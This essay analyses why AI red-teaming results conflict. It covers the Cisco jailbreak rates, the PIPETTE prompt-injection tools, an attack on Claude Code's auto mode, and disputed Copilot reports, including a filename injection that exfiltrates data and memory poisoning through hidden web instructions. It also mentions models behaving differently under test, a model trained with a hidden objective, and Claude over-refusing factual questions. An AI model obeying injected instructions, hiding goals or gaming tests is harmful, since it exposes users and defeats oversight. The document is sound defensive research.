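Ren and colleagues interviewed people working in China, whom they found through social networks and other participants. Five were university researchers. The rest included company red-teamers, outside contractors, engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, and a product manager. More than half had less than a year of experience.

The red-teamers disagreed about what their job was. Contractors who tested other organisations' systems described it as simulated hacking to find technical flaws. A tester inside a technology company said he was testing the users as well as the system, to see how they reacted. A specialist in risk management compared the work to content moderation done in advance.

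They also gave different answers when the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect. One named people who easily believe misinformation, another named teenagers, and a third named only the customers of her company's shopping platform. A product manager for an education system wanted the tests to cover misleading answers to schoolchildren, which his team called "not good" rather than harmful. He could count a polite but wrong answer about history as a finding, while most of the others could consider it irrelevant.

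Some testers had little room for judgment. One worked on a bot that comments on social media posts. Each of the four team members monitored a different list of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists. Another tester received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. Two testers with the same list would easily agree on whether a term had appeared, but both would also pass a dangerous answer that used none of the terms.

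Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A basic design flaw is expensive to fix at that stage. Company politics affected which findings a team pursued. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later.

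Another contractor described a test of weather-forecasting software. His team got into the system behind it and could pause its sensors. They also made it produce false reports of weather disasters. Managers were amused at first and considered using the reports in social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The contractor said the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw. In his account, the disagreement was about whether anyone should keep looking for flaws, and nobody disputed that the attack had worked.

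Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They use "inertia" for habits that keep a team from finding much. For example, one manager told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. That assumption is risky. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Another participant saw the opposite problem, in which testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack where the defenders expected it.

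Incentives from outside the company also mattered. A red-teamer in e-commerce said that her firm aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety. She reasoned that regulators would single out the least compliant firm, while the safest one would sacrifice its customers' experience. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy". This strategy gives a company a reason to treat a finding as serious only if a regulator is likely to notice it.

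Red-teamers often lacked the standing to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. If severity ratings are negotiated in such groups, seniority could easily affect them, though the study didn't follow any ratings through to a decision.

The interviews were anonymous, so participants had good reason to speak frankly about their employers, but the study includes only their side. The managers who stopped the weather test may have been protecting a service that people were using. The two most vivid stories of pressure from above could also describe a single project, since both contractors quoted earlier mentioned false weather alerts and participants helped recruit one another.

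### How common the disagreements are

These interviews are good evidence of red-teamers' reasons and constraints. A published dataset wouldn't show that a boss wanted the blue team to win, or that a lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming had violated the terms of use, as happened to one of the 22 dataset researchers. But neither study had participants judge the same finding, so some of their apparent disagreements may come from working on different products. The interviews also can't show how often red-teamers disagree or who is right.

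The differences that participants described in interviews also appear in published red-teaming instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some never stated what counts as harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each. The expertise required ranged from none in particular to that of licensed professionals or security specialists. The review covers only public material, though, and people who wrote different instructions might still agree if they met.

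No recent survey seems to ask red-teamers to rank findings or kinds of harm. The closest is probably *Expert Survey* (2025), which ran online from December 2024 to March 2025 and asked experts how important and how tractable they considered different areas of research on AI reliability and security. However, someone could consider an area of research vital and still give a particular finding from it the lowest priority for repair.

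Experts seem to agree that red teaming should happen. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 98% of leading experts on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) supported a set of precautions that included outside red teams. That result is little help in deciding what those teams should look for. A more useful survey would have security testers, safety researchers and product managers rank the same twenty findings.

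### Security and safety

Some differences in priorities are older than language models. People trained in security usually start with an adversary and a boundary the adversary should not cross, while people trained in safety start with who could get hurt, whether or not anyone attacks.

The best argument for the security approach is that it forces a team to set priorities. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that red teams profile likely attackers' goals, resources and usual methods, then imitate them. Attackers take the easiest route, so a team that spends a month on an ingenious jailbreak may miss an ordinary software flaw that exposes the same data. Imitating a realistic attacker also gives a team reason to discard some findings, such as instructions that a web search would turn up. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teams because they tend to end exercises when harmful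 content appears and their reports rarely compare it with what people could do using conventional tools.

Security testers also have procedures for some of the conflicts that Ren and colleagues found. Before a test, the red team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which define what the team may attack, what it must report and what legal protection it has. The contractors on the weather project might have had a stronger case for continuing if the client had agreed in writing to an attack on the sensors. Such rules would make it harder to change the scope after an embarrassing result, though they wouldn't stop a boss from hinting.

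The case for the safety approach starts from the point that a system can be unsafe even when it works as intended. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car can meet this requirement and still force other drivers to brake hard, so it needs a separate safety requirement that limits how sharply it may make others brake, accelerate or swerve. No attacker is involved, and a test that checked only whether the car reached its lane would miss the danger.

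Language models can cause harm in the same way. One of Ren's participants worked on a therapy chatbot that used psychological questionnaires designed for clinics. Psychologists had found nothing wrong with the questionnaires, but when an AI administered them, the long assessments confused or annoyed some users and could make others anxious. The team shortened them. A red team that considered only malicious users would have no reason to test for this.

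*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* extends the argument to the whole life of a system. It proposes that red teams start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until its retirement. They would also look for slow declines in performance as the world changes, which can cause harm without an attack or sudden failure. The paper's central question is what the developers did, or didn't do, that could lead to failure under real conditions.

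This approach has no natural stopping point, because almost anything a general-purpose chatbot does could hurt someone. Khlaaf proposes writing down the conditions a system is meant to operate in, as developers of self-driving cars do, and looking for hazards within and at the edges of those conditions. She considered the risks of general models intractable to evaluate without such a description. Her method seems right for a therapy chatbot or a homework assistant, but is harder to apply to a product sold for nearly every purpose.

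Red-teamers can also disagree about whether a finding is a safety or a security problem. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead divides them by intent, counting accidental failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks or misuse as security problems. A jailbreak that produces bomb instructions is mainly a safety problem by Khlaaf's definition, because the harm is to the outside world. By the other definition it is a security problem, because someone misused the model on purpose. The label matters in practice if an organisation uses it to decide which team gets the money or handles the report.

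Neither tradition covers the whole field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* compares 69 papers on cyber red teams with 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for ordinary weaknesses or exploiting them. The paper therefore argues for merging the two kinds of team, though it accepts that security testers would need psychologists or sociologists for some work. It also reports the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that it needs separate rules and reporting centres. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also favours borrowing from cybersecurity, but acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting.

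A merged team would still have to decide what to fix first. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends ranking vulnerabilities by their risk and by how likely someone is to exploit them. A homework assistant that misleads pupils in ordinary use could rank low on such a list, since the harm occurs without anyone exploiting anything. Khlaaf would rank it by the severity and frequency of the harm, so it could come near the top if thousands of children used it every day.

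## Different methods applied to the same system

Unlike raters who judge the same output, red teams that search separately may never see the failures the others find. Their reports can therefore conflict even if the teams would agree on how to judge every output.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists test conditions such as the make-up of the team and the number of attack rounds. These conditions tend to change together. In the early exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, crowdworkers had limited time and reached the model only through an API (an interface for sending requests and receiving answers). Experts usually had the same kind of access, but developers sometimes gave them a version without safety guardrails. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used the first round to decide where to look next. If an expert team finds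 more than a crowd, the reason may be its expertise, but it may also be the time it had, its access to the model or hints from an earlier round.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports controlled simulations in which changing the kind of risk named in the instructions shifted the resulting harms about as much as changing the model did. The paper concludes that an attack success rate (ASR) can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce it, which is right at least for comparisons between teams.

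The model may also behave differently for different teams. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A team whose test is obviously artificial could therefore see better behaviour than one whose test looks like ordinary work.

### Single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies in two ways for the network and security company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks over several turns of conversation, or about 466 per model. In these, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing, taking on a persona or splitting the task into parts.

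The order of the models changed with the method. The table shows the ASR for eight of them, with the single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 taken from SC Media:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 16% |
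| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off were almost equally vulnerable to single prompts. In conversations, Grok had the highest ASR of the 15 models and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest. A red team that used only single prompts and one that used only conversations would agree that GPT-5.4 resists attacks better than Grok, but they would disagree sharply about how vulnerable Nova 2 Lite is.

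Conley and Chang argue that multi-turn tests matter because real attackers persist. For most of the models in the table, a single-turn test would have missed much of the risk. The results for Amazon's Nova models are odder, because extra turns shouldn't make an attacker weaker. Someone with a whole conversation could always open with the single prompt that works best. If single prompts succeeded against Nova Micro 65% of the time and multi-turn attacks only 31%, the multi-turn attackers can't have been using the same prompts with the same success.

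The two tests differed in more than the number of turns. Cisco's researchers chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and the two sets of results use different topic labels. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among single prompts, while murder had the highest in conversations. Some of this change in ranking may come from what the attackers asked for. A cleaner experiment would use the same harmful goals in both tests and let the multi-turn attacker start from the single prompt.

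Small differences in the multi-turn ranking mean little. Six models had rates between 11% and 14%, and with about 466 attacks on each, the margin of error is roughly ±3 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the attacks came from fewer than 100 conversations per model and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. The large reversals are much larger than this margin.

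The attackers' choice among five conversational strategies mattered less on average than which model they attacked. Across all the models, the attack success rate ranged from 20% for Crescendo, which escalates gradually, to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok with reasoning off did badly under all five.

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) by 45 points. Two teams that both say they tested "Grok 4.1 Fast" could therefore report very different rates from identical attacks if only one of them turned reasoning on.

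Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, and they used the existing labels without rechecking them. According to SC Media, Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as guardrails and monitoring. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. That is a good reason for another team to repeat the test, though it doesn't explain why the order changed.

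### More attacks and a weaker defence

Cisco's two methods identified different models as the weaker one. Two automated attack tools can also report different numbers of vulnerabilities in the same model, and the tool that reports more isn't necessarily more useful to the people who have to fix the model.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever the target agent carries out the attacker's task. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

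The team then trained the agent to resist each collection and tested the result on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that the agent had never seen. They did this with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and supervised training taught it to copy correct actions. They repeated everything with a second model, Llama-8B, on which the two tools had collected similar numbers of attacks (1,783 and 1,671). The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the trained agent:

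| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but the difference was only one or two tasks in every comparison except the first. Even the first, 11 tasks against 19, gives a p-value of about 0.1 on a standard exact test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Still, thousands of extra attacks produced no visible improvement, which should worry anyone who measures a red team's work by the number of successful attacks.

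He and colleagues think repetition is probably part of the cause. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can collect more rewards by rewording the trick than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

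To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, then grouped the descriptions into a list of basic techniques. They rebuilt the list at intervals as each collection of attacks grew, and another language model graded from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stalled or drifted down after the first two intervals. PIPETTE, the team's own tool, earns an extra reward for techniques that aren't yet on its list, and it reached about 0.60.

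These scores fit the explanation but don't establish it. The unfamiliar attacks all came from one family, and nobody has checked the grader against human judgment, as Help Net Security points out. The researchers also had their own tool to promote. A direct test would be to remove the near-duplicates from PISmith's collection, retrain the agent and see whether the defence held up equally well.

PISmith may still be the better tool for someone who wants to know how exposed the original agent is, since its attacks succeeded on twice as many tasks. But a developer planning a repair needs to know how many different techniques worked. These two people could disagree about which tool is stronger while accepting all the same results.

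### Zero and 80 per cent on one coding agent

Even a varied set of attacks may miss one that a determined person would find. Two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the summer of 2026 differ sharply for this reason. Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, an automated check decides which actions to allow, so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from another firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models.

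Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, wanted to see whether that result would hold under a targeted attack. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he describes how an ordinary request to summarise a website led the agent to run an attacker's code. He tried three variants five times each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley gives the results as three, three and four successes, which are success rates of 60% to 80%.

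Other tests of Opus 5 gave figures in between. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes several from Anthropic's own documentation for the model, including one from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, auto mode, 72 scenarios run 10 times each | 0% |
| Browser tests, auto mode, 129 scenarios | 0% |
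| Browser tests without auto mode's safeguards | 3.7% |
| Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Rehberger, auto mode, three variants run 5 times each | 60–80% |

Rehberger's attack succeeded in four of five runs. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so 80% isn't a reliable measurement. But the sample is large enough for his purpose, because it shows that the rate for that attack isn't near zero. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

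The commissioned test has a larger sample, but its 720 attempts are probably not independent, because ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If they were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%, and it applies only to the kind of scenarios that Trajectory Labs wrote.

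Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a fixed set of attacks works on average. Rehberger looked for one attack that works, then measured how often it succeeds. The firm's average can't reflect a dangerous attack that isn't in its set. Even if the firm had added Rehberger's scenario to its 72 and got his overall rate of 10 in 15, the average would have risen from 0% to only 0.9%.

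The attacks also had different targets. Trajectory Labs had optimised its scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the reported results, so every model in the test faced attacks designed for a different model. Rehberger designed his for Opus 5 in auto mode. The agents trained with PIPETTE showed a similar but smaller gap between ready-made and adapted attacks. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models, while attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

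The two tests may have covered different kinds of vulnerability. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, first treated Rehberger's result as an example of it, but changed his mind after a reader pointed out that the agent never follows a malicious instruction from the website. Instead, it makes a series of reasonable-looking decisions in an environment the attacker has set up. On a strict definition of prompt injection, Rehberger's attack falls outside the category that Trajectory Labs tested, so the 0% result would stand even if his attack worked every time. The distinction probably matters little to users, since a successful attack runs a stranger's code on their computer either way.

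The commissioned test also shows little about how much auto mode helps. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, the newest Claude models had an average ASR of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the ASR fell from 19% with full access to 6% under OpenAI's automatic review.

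Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The 0% is a fair description of the test, but readers would be wrong to take it as the chance that an attacker will succeed.

### Several teams, one model

Apollo Research, a UK safety company, also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that auto mode's check missed. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers inserted into coding sessions, while the testers caught 14%.

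The miss rates of 7% and 11% are consistent with Trajectory Labs' 0% because the tests were set up differently. Apollo and the study with paid testers gave the automated check an attack or a dangerous command directly. In Trajectory Labs' commissioned test, the model first had to follow the injected instructions, which it almost never did. The published results don't compare the teams' individual findings, so they don't show how many weaknesses two teams both found.

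A few exercises were designed for more than one team. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do whatever reward models (programs that score answers during training) wrongly favour, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three worked out the hidden objective.

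The three teams that succeeded could study the model's internal workings and its training data, while the team that failed could only send the model requests and read its answers. This suggests that access mattered more than ingenuity, but only one team had restricted access, so the difference could also have come from the people on the teams. The researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell that a team had missed something. In ordinary red teaming, a team's failure to find anything doesn't show whether there was anything to find.

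In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and included their own models for comparison. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 performed well in both sets of tests. Other findings came from only one company's tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused a large share of factual questions, in some cases up to 70%, to avoid giving wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse.

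The two companies mostly ran different tests, so when only one reported a finding, the other may not have planned to test for it and didn't necessarily miss it. To learn whether two teams would find the same vulnerabilities, someone has to give them the same scope and let them work separately.

Evaluations with the same scope can still produce conflicting results if their tasks differ. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and both tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On the American institute's public challenges, o1 did better than every comparison model. On one level of the British institute's challenges, some of which were private, it did worse than the best comparison model. Someone who read only one institute's results could have misjudged whether o1 was an improvement.

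### Estimating what nobody found

If two teams share a scope, the overlap between their findings can give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992) applied this method, called capture–recapture, to software inspection in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*.

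Suppose that team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 30, and 6 of them are the same. Team B has found 6 of team A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If team B is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 findings are also about 30% of the total:

estimated total = (20 × 30) / 6 = 100

Together, the teams have found 20 + 30 − 6 = 44 different flaws, so about 56 remain. The estimated total of 100 is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 200 if the teams had 3 flaws in common, and 67 if they had 9. Chance alone could easily change the overlap by that much.

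The calculation also assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Red teams are likely to violate both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 flaws, but both teams use the same attack tool, which can reach only 50 of them. If the teams independently find 20 and 30 of those 50, they will have about 12 in common, and the estimate will be 20 × 30 / 12 = 50, which leaves out the 50 flaws the tool can't reach.

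Unequal difficulty has a similar effect even when the teams work independently. Suppose that 20 of the 100 flaws are easy to find and 80 are hard:

| | Easy flaws (20) | Hard flaws (80) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | finds 80%, or 16 | finds 5%, or 4 | 20 |
| Team B | finds 90%, or 18 | finds 15%, or 12 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 14.4 | 0.6 | 15 |

The estimate is now 600 / 15 = 40. The teams have found 35 different flaws and would conclude that about 5 remain, when 65 actually do. Their findings overlap heavily because both teams found the obvious flaws, so the overlap is very weak evidence about the hard ones.

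Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. If security testers find mostly technical flaws and psychologists find mostly social ones, they may share only two findings, and the estimate rises to 300 whatever the true total is. A small overlap can therefore mean that many flaws remain undiscovered, or only that the teams looked in different places.

Software researchers have checked such estimates against inspections where they knew the number of defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This version works better with more inspectors, which is a problem for red teaming, where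 even two independent teams with the same scope are unusual.

Red teams also have to decide when two findings are the same flaw. An inspector can identify a flaw in a document by its line number, but a language model's failures have no such location. If every distinct wording counted as a flaw, PISmith and RL-Hammer might have almost no findings in common, and the estimated total would be enormous. Counting techniques instead could make their findings overlap almost completely, and the estimate would then suggest that hardly any flaws were left to find.

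## Disputes over reported flaws

People who report a flaw to a vendor usually include steps to reproduce it, but the two sides may still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. The vendor's ruling determines whether the finder gets paid and whether anyone has to fix the product. Three disclosures from 2025 and 2026 are useful to compare because the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports from outside researchers, reviewed all three. Microsoft rejected two and accepted one.

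### Four reports about Copilot

On 6 January 2026, the security news site BleepingComputer reported a dispute between Microsoft and John Russell, a security engineer who said he had found four vulnerabilities in Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. According to a summary by the security company TecnetOne, Russell used both direct and indirect prompt injection to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The two methods presumably count as two of the four vulnerabilities. (Many security researchers call prompt injection "direct" when users type the instructions themselves.) He also got around a ban on certain file types by converting a file to base64, which represents any file as plain text, and rebuilding it inside the session. He also ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

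Microsoft closed the cases. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet that covered BleepingComputer's article, lists reasons the company might rule such reports out of scope. The behaviour might not cross a security boundary (a line separating what different users or programs may access), it might affect only the finder's own environment, or it might reveal only low-privilege information that Microsoft doesn't treat as sensitive.

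These grounds largely follow rules that Microsoft had already published. Microsoft (2023) introduced its severity classification for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing a report's impact. In the current version, Microsoft states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. It rates prompt injection "Critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to click at least once.

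Under the classification, Russell is therefore wrong about the system prompt report. The other two reports are harder to judge. A command that runs in an isolated environment matters if it can escape or reach someone else's data, and neither TecnetOne nor Mynavi News describes an escape. Bypassing the file restriction might be serious if Microsoft blocks certain files because they could damage the software that processes them, but it matters little if Microsoft blocks them only because Copilot handles them badly.

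Russell could still find some support in Microsoft's document. Its example of prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that overrides the system prompt and changes the model's behaviour, and at least one of his reports seems to fit that description. But the definition above the example also requires a specific security impact. Russell and Microsoft could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same table if he focused on how the attack works and Microsoft focused on what it achieves.

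Other researchers took both sides. One supported Russell with an earlier case in which instructions hidden in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. That example is arguably stronger than Russell's own, because the person who opens the document may not be the one who planted the instructions. Others argued that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so nobody could eliminate prompt injection without making the product much less useful. Mynavi News also reports an intermediate view, that the findings were vulnerabilities caused by poor input checking, but that reporting each instance separately was the wrong way to get them fixed.

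Russell replied that the behaviour couldn't be an unavoidable limit of the technology because Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. HackingPassion, a security blog, repeats his claim that Claude refused all of them. If so, this is good evidence that the behaviour isn't inevitable, though refusing a few inputs doesn't show that a model would resist reworded ones. It also doesn't address Microsoft's main objection, because a preventable behaviour can still be harmless.

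BleepingComputer concluded that the two sides were using different definitions. Russell counted any bypass of an assistant's intended limits as a vulnerability, whereas Microsoft also required that a boundary be crossed. The first definition would force vendors to treat many harmless tricks as security flaws, while the second makes it easy to dismiss a weakness until someone finds a way to hurt another person with it. Microsoft's rule seems reasonable for deciding what to repair urgently when a company has limited engineering time, but it is less suitable for deciding which weaknesses are worth knowing about.

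### A file name and a poisoned memory

The second rejected report did involve a possible victim. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on Copilot Chat, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The attacker adds a file to a software project and gives it a name that tells any AI assistant to open it and follow the instructions inside. The assistant automatically receives the project's file names along with the user's message. If a victim downloads the project and types anything, even "hello", the assistant can read the file and run a program that sends data from the victim's computer to the attacker.

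Tenable rated the flaw "Medium" and acknowledged that exploiting it didn't always work. Some of the actions also needed the user's approval. Tenable argued that people may approve such requests quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a set-up program is an ordinary step in many projects.

Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability. Its code editor's Workspace Trust feature asks users whether they trust a folder before enabling functions that could run code. Microsoft considered the attack consistent with that design, and according to Tenable's advisory, no fix will be released. The decision came 58 days after Tenable submitted the finding, but for about half of that time Microsoft was waiting for a video, and Tenable had not noticed the request.

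Microsoft's argument is partly convincing. Someone who trusts a malicious project can be attacked without any AI, for example by running its set-up program by hand. But a user who types "hello" hasn't asked to run anything, and may have trusted the folder only to edit its files. It is also doubtful how much the approval step helps. The paid testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code were using a different product, but their results support Tenable's concern about hasty approvals.

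The attack also complicates Russell's comparison, because Tenable had set Copilot Chat to use Claude Sonnet 4. A Claude model inside a Microsoft product followed Tenable's inputs, even though Claude may have refused Russell's. Whether an attack works evidently depends on the inputs and the surrounding software as well as the company that trained the model.

The accepted report came from Varonis, another security company, and described a chain of weaknesses in Copilot that the company named CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* relays Varonis's account that an attacker could access the text of a victim's emails, stored files and calendar events. In another part of the chain, the attacker prepared a web page containing hidden instructions. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise the page, the instructions entered Copilot's permanent memory for that user and stayed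 there even after a password change. Varonis notified Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and later fixed it.

### What separated acceptance from rejection

| Report | Who could be harmed | What has to happen | Microsoft's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's four findings | Only the finder, in Microsoft's view | The finder manipulates his own session | Out of scope |
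| Tenable's file name | Someone who opens a malicious project | The user trusts the folder, sends a message and may have to approve actions | Not a vulnerability |
| Varonis's CoSnitch | A Copilot user with private data or a stored memory | For the memory attack, the user asks for a summary of a web page | Accepted and rated 8.8 |

Reports seem to have needed a separate victim to be accepted, but Tenable's case shows that this wasn't sufficient. Requiring user interaction didn't rule out a report, since Microsoft's classification allows for clicks and the CoSnitch memory attack depended on a request from the user. The outcome probably depended on whether the user's action implied accepting the risk. Microsoft treats trusting a folder as accepting the risk of what it contains, but a user who asks for a summary of a web page hasn't agreed to let the page's author rewrite the assistant's memory.

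Reprompt, another Copilot flaw from January 2026, fits the same pattern. HackingPassion reports that a single click on a link could let an attacker collect a victim's location, recently used files and conversation history, and Microsoft patched the flaw. Anyone might click a link during ordinary work without meaning to trust its sender.

Other explanations are possible with so few cases. Varonis may have documented its attack better or reported a flaw that was easier to fix. The finder's reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft also rejected the report from Tenable, a well-known security company.

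All the parties also have an interest in how the cases are judged. Tenable and Varonis sell security products and benefit from finding serious flaws in well-known software. Russell had an interest in showing that his work should count. Microsoft saves money and avoids embarrassment when a report is found to describe intended behaviour. The technical steps in Tenable's advisory are the most useful part of these accounts because another tester can try them. The finders' claims about how much damage an attack could do in practice deserve more caution.

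Public disputes are also a selected sample. Russell and Tenable published after Microsoft had rejected their reports, while Varonis's report became news as a serious flaw that Microsoft had fixed. A report that the vendor quietly accepts, or that the finder drops after a refusal, may never reach the press. Some programmes also restrict publication. Participants in one of Anthropic's bounty programmes, for instance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't describe even a resolved jailbreak without permission. The published cases are therefore good evidence of why people disagree, but not of how often they disagree or how often vendors are wrong.

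### Judging a model by its documentation

The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, a public exercise at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, tried another way to settle what counts as a flaw (CSET, 2024). All participants tested the same language model. There was no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers used the model card, which described how the model and its safeguards were supposed to behave. A behaviour counted as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card.

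Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, such as personal data, instructions for a crime or agreement with a bigoted statement; a single example wasn't enough. They ran the prompts with Inspect, a testing framework from the British AI Safety Institute. A team of judges then reviewed every report by hand throughout the weekend.

Russell's file upload might have been a valid finding under this rule. If Copilot's documentation promised to block certain files, getting one through would break that promise even though nobody else was affected. Tenable's attack would be harder to classify, because a coding assistant's documentation might well warn that a trusted folder can run code.

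The rule lets both sides point to the same text, but its weakness is that the developer writes that text. A developer who promises very little has few promises to break, while one who describes the model's limits carefully gives red-teamers more to test the model against. The two sides can also disagree about what "significantly" means. CSET's researchers thought that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is still deeply subjective in many cases, and that automated tools can't decide for an organisation.

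The demand for statistical evidence removes one source of disagreement but can introduce another. Suppose the rule is that an attack must work at least half the time, and its true success rate is exactly 50%. The finder and the vendor each try it ten times. Each has a 62% chance of seeing five or more successes, so the probability that one of them sees enough and the other doesn't is

2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 47%

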